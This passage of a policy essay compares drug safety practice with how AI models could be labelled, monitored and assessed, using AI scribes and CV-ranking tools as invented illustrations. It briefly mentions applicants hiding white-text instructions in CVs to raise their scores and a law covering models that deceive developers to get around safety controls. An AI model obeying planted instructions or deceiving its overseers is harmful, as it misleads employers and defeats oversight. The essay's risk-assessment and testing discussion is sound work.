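A reaction that never appeared in a study still needs a frequency band if it is reported later. The Commission's method is to divide 3 by the number of people studied, which gives an upper limit for the reaction's rate. Suppose the true rate is p and X people took the drug. The chance that none of them had the reaction is (1 − p)^X, or roughly e^(−pX), which falls to 5% when pX is about 3. A rate above 3/X would therefore probably have produced at least one case. If 3,600 people took a drug and none had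 the reaction, the upper limit is 3/3,600, or 1 in 1,200, and the company must call the reaction "rare". It can't claim "very rare" because it hasn't studied enough people.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. To support a claim that a failure is very rare, a developer would need more than 30,000 relevant test cases in which it did not occur. Drug trials before approval seldom include close to that many patients. A developer can run a model on 30,000 recordings fairly cheaply, but checking the results costs more.

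Balendran and colleagues propose a table of this kind for every AI system in healthcare, listing known adverse events by seriousness and frequency. It would also give the risks for particular groups of patients, or a statement that reliable information is missing.

The bands would make different products easier to compare, but only if everyone counted the same thing. Drug companies count patients, whereas Koenecke and colleagues counted short audio snippets. Whisper hallucinated in 1.4% of the snippets, which would make the failure "common". But a consultation contains many snippets. If it had 50 (a number invented for illustration) and each carried an independent 1.4% risk, about half of all consultations would contain a hallucination, which would make the same failure "very common". A hospital would probably care more about the rate per consultation, so an AI label would have to state the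 unit next to the band.

### One entry written out

A label could give hospital managers information that a general disclaimer leaves out. For the billing model's use in referrals, a developer might write a disclaimer like this invented one: "This model may produce inaccurate or biased outputs and should be used with caution in clinical settings." A manager who read it would not know which patients were at risk or what to check.

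Gerke describes a widely used US algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. It predicted the cost of their care, which its users treated as a sign of how ill the patients were. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and many missed out on extra help they needed. Billing codes could mislead a hospital in a similar way, because they record what staff charged for and leave out care that a patient needs but has not yet received.

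Here is what a usable entry might look like. The model, the tests and every number are invented.

| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Propose billing codes from clinic notes, for a human coder to approve |
| Conditions | Version 3.1, tested on English notes for 12,000 adults at four US hospitals |
| Observed failure | Misses chronic kidney disease, mostly when the note contains test results but does not name the disease |
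| Rate | 180 of 1,200 patients with the disease (15%, very common); human coders working alone missed 60 (5%) |
| Affected group | Patients who needed an interpreter: 60 of 240 missed (25%), against 120 of 960 others (12.5%) |
| Detection | Compare the proposed codes with the patient's kidney test results |
| Mitigation | Send every mismatch to a human coder before billing |
| Unapproved use | Deciding who sees a specialist: not tested, and patients whose disease the model misses may get no referral |

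In drug terms, the last row is closer to a warning than to a contraindication, because nobody has shown that the model harms patients when a hospital uses it for referrals. But the hospital now knows which failure to check for. It could take the notes of past patients whom its doctors sent to a kidney specialist, run them through the model and count how many the model would have missed. It should not assume 15%, since its patients and its doctors' habits may differ from those in the test.

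The hospital can also see that the mitigation applies to billing, where a human coder reviews the codes before the bill goes out and a missed disease costs the hospital some money. If the hospital used the model to list patients for referral, staff might review the names on the list and never look at the patients it left off.

The developer of the underlying foundation model could not have written most of this entry, because the company that built the billing tool would have run the tests and the developer may never have seen a clinic note from these hospitals. Ghassemi wants developers and deployers to do the initial labelling, which seems right, but a downstream provider would then need to write its own label in addition to the developer's. Otherwise, a hospital could receive an excellent label for the foundation model that doesn't cover how the billing tool handles kidney disease.

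### Who checks the label

A company that published this entry would give its competitors a sales argument. Drug companies have the same reason to leave out bad news, but they don't have the final say on the wording. Under the rules in eCFR, a company must submit its proposed labelling with its application to sell the drug. The text must be accurate, not promotional in tone, and updated when new information makes it misleading. If the company thinks that none of the standard statements about children fits its drug, it must explain why, and the FDA decides whether to allow different wording. The regulator also has the trial results and can compare them with the text. The seller of an AI model usually chooses the tests and writes the card alone.

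This objection is serious partly because it undermines the argument that labels make developers look for limits. Ghassemi's developer would be embarrassed to disclose a training set of male chatbot users, but could avoid the embarrassment if it were free to write "may reflect biases in the training data" instead. Voluntary labelling can even put careful developers at a disadvantage, since a developer that tests thoroughly will find more failures and have a worse-looking label than a rival that never checked. Fixed wording for missing evidence would help, because the rival would have to admit that it had not established whether its model was safe for a given group or task.

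Supporters of labelling accept much of the objection. Ghassemi told MIT News that someone should validate a label's claims before deployment, and suggested that agencies within the US health department could be involved. Gerke wants the FDA to set the standards, either through binding regulations or through guidance, which is quicker to issue and easier to change. She also insists that a label must not excuse selling a badly designed device. In her view, the FDA should not allow a skin cancer tool that fails on dark skin onto the market, even if its label discloses the failure.

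These answers work best for products that a health regulator already controls. Many AI tools fall outside that group, including the AI scribes that the UK's medicines regulator has not classed as medical devices. Sendak and colleagues suggest that hospitals could set up a body to approve each model and its label, similar to the committees many already have to oversee the use of medicines. This body could reject a tool with a vague label, but a single hospital has little power to make a company like OpenAI run another test.

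## The case for finding failures through use

A label can list only the failures that somebody has already found, even if a regulator has checked it. Supporters of monitoring would rely more on reports from use, because they think developers will miss many failures that depend on what customers do with the model, however carefully they test.

Drug regulators have long found safety problems after approving a drug. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, most often by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Drugs approved this way usually have less evidence behind them, so the share that later need safety action may be lower for drugs in general.

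*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes the same case for general-purpose models, which still surprise even their developers after release. It cites social media as a warning. Platforms didn't have to monitor or report harm systematically, so policymakers saw little of it until there was a crisis.

Balendran and colleagues take five practices from drug safety and propose an AI counterpart for each: studies after approval, case reports, a shared vocabulary, tests of causation and a way to spread the findings. Only the studies after approval begin without somebody first noticing a problem. Researchers would retest a system at the same hospital in later years, at other hospitals and in other kinds of clinic, and would observe the people who use it. In Thailand, for example, researchers studied how a system that detects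 diabetic eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions.

### What goes into a report, and who has to send one

A useful report contains enough detail for someone else to work out what happened. For a drug, that includes the dose, the batch number, the reason for taking it and any other medicines the patient took. Balendran and colleagues want AI reports to include the version of the system, the software around it, how that software processed the data and the events that led up to the error. They would accept reports from anyone in contact with the system, including patients. But a patient who finds a wrong diagnosis in their notes can't know which version of which model produced it. The company that makes the scribe would have to help, perhaps by printing on each note a code that identifies the version and the stored record.

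People also have to use the same words for the same failure. Drug safety staff code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA. AI has no equivalent in general use. If one clinic reports a "hallucination", another a "wrong drug" and a third an "inaccurate note", someone searching the database may not realise that all three had the same problem. A single code for hallucination would be too broad, because it would cover both an invented medicine and a stray line at the end of a video's subtitles. A downstream provider needs codes tied to the task, such as "medicine nobody mentioned" or "examination that did not take place".

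*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems in fields including drugs, vaccines, aviation, vehicles and cybersecurity, and proposes two tiers of reporting for AI. Developers would have to report certain severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Downstream companies and users could report less severe harms voluntarily. The mandatory list would start short, because a long or vague one would swamp regulators with poor reports, and regulators could extend it as they learned more.

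Companies have obvious reasons not to report failures, so Gailmard and colleagues propose incentives for doing so. A company that reported promptly and openly would be safe from punitive enforcement unless it had been wilfully negligent or had committed misconduct. It might also get access to pooled data from the rest of the industry in return. Similarly, pilots in the US can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will not suspend their licences for what they report.

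This division of duties suits catastrophic risks better than use-specific failures. A developer may be the first to learn that its model has been stolen, but a clinic or a scribe company will usually be the first to learn that a note describes an examination that never happened. Under the proposal, neither the clinic nor the scribe company would necessarily have to tell anyone. US rules for medical devices already place reporting duties on manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices. A similar duty on downstream providers would lead to many more of these failures being reported.

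### How a signal emerges

A single report of a drug reaction proves little, so regulators look for signals, which are patterns in the reports that suggest an unrecognised hazard. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple way to find signals in the Yellow Card database, the UK's collection of reports on drug reactions. They compared the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction with the same share for drugs in general.

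Suppose a regulator holds 2,000 reports about AI scribes, of which 200 concern a product called Scribe A. All the numbers are invented.

| | Reports of an invented medicine | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | a = 30 | b = 170 |
| All other scribes | c = 90 | d = 1,710 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]. Here that is (30/200) / (90/1,800) = 0.15/0.05 = 3. The share of reports that involve invented medicines is three times as large for Scribe A as for its competitors.

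Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product made no difference to the type of report. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more roughly one time in 20. Scribe A's value is about 32, so the product meets all three conditions.

A signal is only a reason to investigate. When Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 newly marketed drugs with especially high numbers of reports, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

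The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, tested whether this kind of screening finds problems sooner. It applied the ratio retrospectively to reports from September 2003 to March 2007, when 191 products had 532 new adverse reactions added to their labels. According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, the screening could have detected about 54% of the clinically important problems earlier than routine methods did. EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices* cautions that such methods do not have this advantage for every type of reaction.

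The reporting ratio compares shares of reports, so it can't show how often Scribe A fails. The ratio would be 3 whether Scribe A produced its 30 bad notes in ten thousand consultations or ten million. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to invented medicines. If Scribe A crashed for a day and 400 doctors reported the crash, invented medicines would fall from 15% of its reports to 5%, and the signal would disappear.

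A failure can also go undetected when competing products share a foundation model. If Scribe A and all its competitors used the same model, and that model tended to invent medicines, a high share of every scribe's reports would be about invented medicines and every ratio would be close to 1. An analyst would need to group the products by underlying model and compare them with products built on other models, which is possible only if the reports name the model.

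### Replaying a case

A high ratio does not prove that a drug caused the harm. Doctors sometimes test this by stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away (dechallenge), or by giving it again to see whether the reaction returns (rechallenge). Rechallenge can provide strong evidence, but doctors can rarely justify it when the drug may have caused a life-threatening reaction. Investigators then grade the link as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", with separate categories for cases they cannot judge.

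An investigator can often repeat an AI failure without hurting anyone. Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducing the error under the exact conditions in which it occurred, then varying those conditions. They also recommend ablation studies, in which investigators remove or replace one part of the system at a time to find which part caused the error.

For a scribe, the investigator would retrieve the recording, instructions, settings and model version, and run them again. Generative models can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun without the error would prove little. Suppose the scribe invents a medicine in 12 of 100 reruns. The investigator cuts a long silence from the recording, runs it another 100 times and gets no invented medicines. The investigator then restores the silence, switches to the previous model version and again gets none. The likely cause is the way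 the newer version handles silence, and every company that uses that version can now test its own product on recordings with long silences.

Investigators have better tools for tracing AI errors than drug reactions because they can replay a case, but only if somebody has kept the data. Nabla's scribe erased its recordings, so an investigator could not have replayed a consultation. Balendran and colleagues also note that analysts would need access to patients' records, whereas drug safety researchers can work with de-identified data. A replay can show where an error came from, but not whether it harmed the patient, which depends on who read the note and what they did next.

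### Getting the finding onto the label

DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* describes how reports to the FDA and in the medical literature linked oral anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, to uterine bleeding that might require surgery. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's programme for studying the safety of products in use, then ran a study that supported the link. This led the FDA in 2021 to require manufacturers to add a warning across the whole class of drugs.

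A little over half of the potential signals that the FDA identified between 2008 and 2019 had led to regulatory action by December 2021. HealthDay News (2022) reports on a study by Dhodapkar and colleagues, who found 603 such signals. The FDA had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action.

A US drug company can add or strengthen a warning on a drug's label without an order or prior approval from the FDA, although most changes to the label's text need approval first. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a company with newly acquired information can make the change as soon as the FDA receives its application. The company also needs sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm, a condition the FDA set out in the Federal Register (2008). It can delete an unsupported claim by the same route, but it needs prior approval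 to add a new use and, generally, to change the highlights at the front of the label.

A developer can change a model card in minutes because nobody has to approve it, but getting customers to notice the change is harder. A scribe company that read the card in March has little reason to read it again in June. The equivalent of the drug rule would be a dated entry giving the task, the failure, the affected versions and the evidence, and a notice to every company the developer knows is using the model. To remove the warning later, the developer should have to publish its reasons and, ideally, persuade an outside reviewer.

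A scribe company that received the notice would then need to replay similar cases in its own product, decide whether the failure affected its customers and update the label it gives to hospitals. If investigators traced the failure to the foundation model, every company that built on the model would need to do the same, much as every manufacturer of the anticoagulants had to add the warning.

### Reports that nobody sends

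All of this depends on people reporting harm, and mostly they don't. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme.

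Yet regulators learn much from the few reports they get. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on such reports. This is partly because the reporting ratio stays the same if every kind of report becomes scarcer by the same proportion. With a tenth as many reports in each cell of the Scribe A table, the ratio would still be 3. But chi-squared would fall from about 32 to about 3, below the threshold, and the regulator would miss the signal until more reports came in. A widely used product can therefore produce a signal even when most people never report anything, but a product with few users may not.

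Uneven reporting does more damage, and it is especially likely with AI. A doctor will notice when an AI scribe crashes, but may not realise that an old note saying a patient's chest was clear came from a telephone consultation, with no chest examination. If a tool leaves a patient off a referral list, there may be no visible sign of the error. A regulator could therefore receive many reports of crashes and hardly any of the errors most likely to hurt someone. The remedy is to look for those errors by checking a random sample of notes against the recordings, as Fox and colleagues did for their consultations.

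### Reports about AI medical devices

The FDA already collects reports of problems with AI medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the agency's database of these reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Their abstract refers to about 950 AI devices, but the dataset they analysed links 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Nearly two thirds of those reports concern two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest product categories account for about 82%. Even the lower figure means that most devices had few reports or none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*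 similarly found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

A device with few reports is not necessarily safe. One hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. The glucose monitor had 275, many of which described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Its manufacturer may also have been unusually diligent about reporting. As Babic and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compare the products' safety without knowing how often people used each one.

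The reports also lacked the details that matter most for use-specific failures. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The classifications could also mislead. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to their descriptions, neither death was related to the device.

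Some failures can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. The device may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees a few of those patients would have no reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, along with performance checks.

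A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the reports miss. It followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which were recalled. A search of the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries found nothing about 22 of the recalled devices. The search used device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports, but the faults in many of these devices must still have been found some other way. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how people used them, which is also the kind of problem a developer is least able to foresee.

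A foundation model's failures would be harder to sort than those of these devices, most of which do one narrow job.

### What developers can see for themselves

The biggest gap in drug reporting is that it doesn't count how often a drug is used. A developer that offers its model through an API could avoid this gap, because it can record how many requests it handled, for which customers and with which version of the model. It can also look for failures that nobody reported to a regulator, such as the hallucinations that OpenAI's users flag.

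But the developer sees only part of what happened. If a scribe company sends it a transcript to summarise, the developer can't hear the consultation and won't learn whether the doctor corrected the note. The hospital may know both, but not how often the same failure occurred elsewhere. Calculating a failure rate would require information from each of them. Stanford HAI points out that private companies hold most of the information on how these systems perform after release. A hospital may also have good privacy reasons for not letting a developer keep its requests.

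A developer could have another AI model search stored conversations for errors, rather than relying on people to notice them. The developer would need to check the results carefully, because Fox and colleagues found that the number of errors a model confirms can depend heavily on its instructions.

New versions also arrive faster than reports can accumulate. At the ten-week pace of Anthropic's last Claude Fable update, a developer would release about 11 versions in the 2.2 years that typically passed before the first safety action on the cancer drugs. Analysts might never get enough reports on a single version to detect a signal, and if they combined reports across versions, they could blame a new version for a fault the developer had already fixed. Old reports would still be useful because the developer could turn every confirmed case into a test and run it on each new version before release,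 which would cost much less than repeating a drug trial.

Developers can do far less for open-weight models, because they can't withdraw downloaded copies or see how companies use them. They depend on reports and outside research. For reports that contain no sensitive data, Balendran and colleagues suggest sites such as GitHub, where programmers already report and discuss software bugs. A scribe company could learn a lot from such a page if its staff kept checking it after the product went on sale.

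### What the law requires companies to report

New laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report only very serious failures. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If an AI scribe wrongly added a medicine to a patient's notes and the patient died from taking it, that would be a serious incident. The scribe company might still not have to report it, because a scribe may not count as high-risk if regulators don't treat it as a medical device. If a pharmacist noticed the error in time,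 it would not be a serious incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers injuries or deaths that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over one, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closely modelled on California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. An AI scribe that put false findings into thousands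 of medical notes would probably fall outside both laws.

The US rules on medical devices have a more suitable threshold. As Babic and colleagues explain, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the same test, a company would have to report a dangerous prescription invented by its AI scribe even if a pharmacist had caught it. Competitors could then check their own products before a patient took a wrongly prescribed drug.

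## The case for assessing risk where the model is used

Reports of harm arrive only after a product has reached patients or customers. Other people want the downstream company that builds the product to find most failures before then. They argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what job it will do, for whom and with what checks, and that a developer supplying thousands of companies can't know this about each of them. They think the developer should provide what is needed for a risk assessment, and the downstream company should carry it out.

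### Why the use matters

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate the point with phishing. Someone might ask a model to write an email about an urgent deadline, with a link to click. The email is harmless if the link leads to a project file and criminal if it leads to a page that steals passwords, but the model receives only the request. A developer would have to stop its model from writing emails to be sure that it never wrote a phishing email.

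Most of the essay concerns misuse of this kind. An AI scribe that invents a medicine is failing an honest user, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They also exclude people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying the model itself makes sense. The essay therefore doesn't excuse a developer from testing its model's medical accuracy. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, which is probably more accurate than the essay's title.

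Ordinary safety engineering offers better support for assessing accidents in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The usual process for managing risk also begins with the intended use, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A team writes down what the system is for, who will use it and what its boundaries are, because these facts determine which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. A company with one product can do this in a page, but the developer of a foundation model has trouble even with this step because its customers will think of uses that the developer has not.

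The developer still has some duties when risk is assessed where the model is used. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. A hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the model's developer can't do for every hospital. But if a language model sometimes reveals personal data from its training, the developer is much better placed to detect and fix the problem.

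These tests can point to different companies. OpenAI controls Whisper and is best able to reduce how often it invents words, but Nabla could more easily foresee that an invented medicine would end up in a patient's file. So both should act. OpenAI should report what it knows about the error, and Nabla should test for it in consultations. Teichmann is less reliable on what the law already requires. He writes that Article 53 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase does not appear in the European Commission's official text.

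### An assessment for one product

Recruitment is a good example because the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk and a bank has helped researchers to develop a checklist for assessing it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this work with staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. The checklist covers a tool that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. It has 94 items and 488 questions, and has not yet been evaluated on a real system. The shorter assessment below is for the same kind of tool, but its details and numbers are invented.

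**The assessment defines the task and the users.** A company is building a tool to rank CVs in Italian and English for a bank that receives 200 applications for a typical job. Recruiters will read the top 20. The other 180 applicants are most at risk, because recruiters won't open their CVs and so can't notice if a score is wrong.

The company lists possible failures by asking what could go wrong at each stage of the tool. The model might miss a job when it reads a two-column CV, or mark down applicants who took a career break. An applicant might hide an instruction in the CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to give a high score. Punzi and colleagues also ask which features of a CV the company assumes will predict job performance, and what would happen if the outside model changed.

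A downstream company can mark each item it takes from the model card as "tested" or "inferred". "Tested" means the developer looked for this failure in conditions similar to the company's. "Inferred" means the company is reasoning from a result about something else.

| Possible failure | What the developer's documents contain | Status | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a CV | Failure rate for instructions hidden in documents | Tested | Repeat with 100 CVs |
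| Misses a job in a two-column CV | Score for reading scanned forms | Inferred | Compare 300 results with the original CVs |
| Ranks Italian CVs below equivalent English ones | Exam results in Italian | Inferred | Translate CVs and compare their scores |
| Marks down career breaks | Nothing | Unknown | Score pairs of CVs |
| Ranks applicants differently after an update | Release dates | Unknown | Rerun every test on each version |

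The inferred items are the easiest to get wrong. A model that does well on Italian exams probably reads Italian CVs well, but the exams provide no evidence that it ranks them fairly against English ones. If the company has time for only a few tests, it should test the items where failure could do the most harm, and not skip one merely because the model card contains an encouraging number.

To test the effect of the career break locally, the company makes 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one CV in each pair includes two years spent caring for a child. It then ranks each CV against the same 199 rivals. In 420 pairs, both versions get the same result. In 60 pairs, only the CV without the break reaches the shortlist, and in 20 pairs, only the CV with the break does.

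If the break made no difference, the 80 pairs with different results should split roughly 40 to 40. The chi-squared value is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, far above the threshold of 4 for drug signals, so the tool almost certainly penalises the break. The company can now remove employment dates from the CVs and rerun the test. Punzi and colleagues suggest this kind of ablation test, in which developers remove one attribute at a time to see how the score changes.

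**Setting controls.** Removing the dates might solve the problem, but it would hide how much experience each applicant has. The company might instead have the tool calculate years of experience separately and pass only the total to the model. It could send CVs in untested languages straight to a recruiter. It could also add ten random CVs from the bottom 180 to every shortlist, without marking them, so that recruiters see some of the applicants the tool rejected.

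To support monitoring, the tool should record each CV, its score and the model version, and alert the company if the share of shortlisted applicants from any group falls sharply. The company can also rerun the paired CVs whenever the developer releases a new version.

### Where the assessment stalls

The company needs little from the developer to define the task and set controls. It first gets stuck when it marks the items, because it can't tell whether the developer never looked for a career-break penalty or found one and left it out. The company can run its own test for the penalty, at some cost, but other gaps are harder to fill.

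If the company tests the tool on a public collection of CVs that the developer also used to train the model, the results may be better than they would be for real applicants. Only the developer can check for this overlap. If the developer changes the model behind its API, every ranking may change overnight, which can interrupt the company's monitoring. The company needs notice of the change, and access to the old version until it has finished its tests. It also can't test for a failure that nobody at the company has thought of, although the developer may have heard of it from another customer.

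Recruiters also need some idea of why an applicant received a low score, or they won't know when to overrule the tool. Punzi and colleagues note that a company using an open model can analyse which parts of a CV influenced the result. With a closed model, it mostly has to change the CV and see how the score changes. EU law reserves the more detailed documentation for the authorities, but Punzi and colleagues argue that downstream providers need some of it to show that their own products comply.

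### A nonprofit's record, and testing in stages

Few companies publish their assessments, but Redo.io, a small nonprofit, has. It makes software for defence lawyers who use California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparity in similar cases. Ordinary code calculates the statistics, and a language model then drafts a report on what they show and which conclusions the data can't support. A lawyer must review every report before filing it.

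*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes how Redo.io tests this system. Komarla founded Redo.io, so this is the organisation's own account. The team completes a card for each round of testing, even if the round doesn't end in a release. The card covers the model, the instructions, the scoring criteria and their weights, the results, and the reasons for the decision. For the second round, the team compared 11 configurations of commercial models on 18 reports, with another AI model scoring each report 15 times. It then tested the chosen configuration on 30 reports, which three experts also scored.

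The AI judge gave the system an average score of 0.92 out of 1, and the experts gave it 0.88. A team that looked only at those averages might have released the system. But the scores were only 0.74 and 0.76 for comparing statistical methods, a skill the team had given five times the weight of any other when it chose the model. The experts also barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The team concluded that its scoring criteria were ambiguous and decided to do another round instead of releasing the system.

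A developer's model card would not have revealed this, because developers are unlikely to test their models on sentencing disparities in California. Relying on the AI judge alone would also have misled the team, because it gave full marks for how the reports handled sample size, while the experts gave 0.80. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge that the team had not set minimum scores in advance, that the card can't show which change improved the results, and that most lawyers would struggle to read it.

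A company can also test a product in real use, under close supervision that it relaxes in stages. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a sample each week.

These numbers would be only modestly reassuring about rare harms. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the European Commission's method of dividing 3 by the number of patients. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be 0.6%. That may be low enough for a system that treats acne, particularly if it can choose only from a short list of creams, but not for one that prescribes blood thinners. The count should start again if the company switches to a new model.

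### The right to ask the developer

In the EU, a company that needs more information about a model can ask its developer. Article 53 of the AI Act entitles downstream providers to the information they need to understand the model well and to comply with the Act themselves. The code of practice, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, is more specific. Developers that sign it must publish contact details for requests and supply the additional information a downstream provider needs for either purpose within 14 days, "save for exceptional circumstances".

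The recruitment company should ask specifically whether the developer has tested if the model scores otherwise identical CVs differently when one includes a career break, and what it found. Even a "no" would be useful, because the company would know that it had to run the test itself. The promise also covers companies that only intend to use a model, so the recruitment company could ask several developers the same question before choosing a model.

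A developer can withhold information to protect trade secrets or intellectual property. It might reasonably refuse to list its training data for this reason, but withholding the result of a bias test would be harder to justify. Requests must also be limited to necessary information, and the developer will be the first to judge what is necessary. The bank that buys the finished tool has no promise of information from the developer and has to go through the company that built the tool.

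According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption for free and open-source models covers only those that developers release without monetisation and with their parameters, architecture and usage information public. A company can examine an open model more closely than a closed one, but it can't tell from the parameters which tests the developer ran.

Fine-tuned models create another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a business that builds on a fine-tuned model may have a right to information about the original but not about the changes.

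For high-risk systems, the AI Act also calls for a written agreement between the supplier and the downstream provider on the information and technical help the provider will get. The EU's AI Office may recommend template terms for these agreements, which would help small companies with little bargaining power. Punzi and colleagues reported that the office had not published any by November 2026.

It is too early to tell how well the right to ask works. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for developers only since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if those discussions are not sufficient. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests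 for information*), to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). These requests came from the regulator, so they don't show whether downstream providers are getting answers to their own.

Downstream providers can now complain to the European Commission if a developer breaks the rules. They must give their name, their reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the case, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises confidentiality, but a start-up that depends on one developer's model may still hesitate to complain. There seem to be no public figures on complaints, or on how often developers meet the 14-day deadline. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates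 models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

Demand for information may also be low for now. The EU has postponed duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026), so the makers of recruitment tools have more time to complete an assessment like the one above.

### What chemicals and car parts add

Chemical suppliers also sell to customers whose uses they may not have considered. For many hazardous substances, the safety data sheet must come with the supplier's description of how customers can use the substance safely, such as by spraying it indoors with a certain level of ventilation. Article 37 of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, sets out what happens when a customer wants to use the substance in a way the description doesn't cover.

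The customer can ask the supplier in writing to include the use in the supplier's assessment. The supplier generally has a month to respond, or until the next delivery if that is later. If it can't support the use because of a danger to health or the environment, it must explain why in writing to the customer and the EU's chemicals agency. Unless an exemption applies, a customer must write its own chemical safety report if it goes outside the supplier's conditions or uses the substance in a way the supplier advises against. Under Article 34, customers must also tell the supplier anything new they learn about the substance's hazards.

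REACH deals with new uses better than a drug label does. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label doesn't have to write an assessment or tell the manufacturer, and the label usually contains nothing about the use. Under REACH, someone normally assesses in writing any use that the supplier has not covered. The EU's code for AI models contains only part of this arrangement. A downstream provider can request information, but the developer does not have to assess the provider's use or explain to a regulator why it can't support that use.

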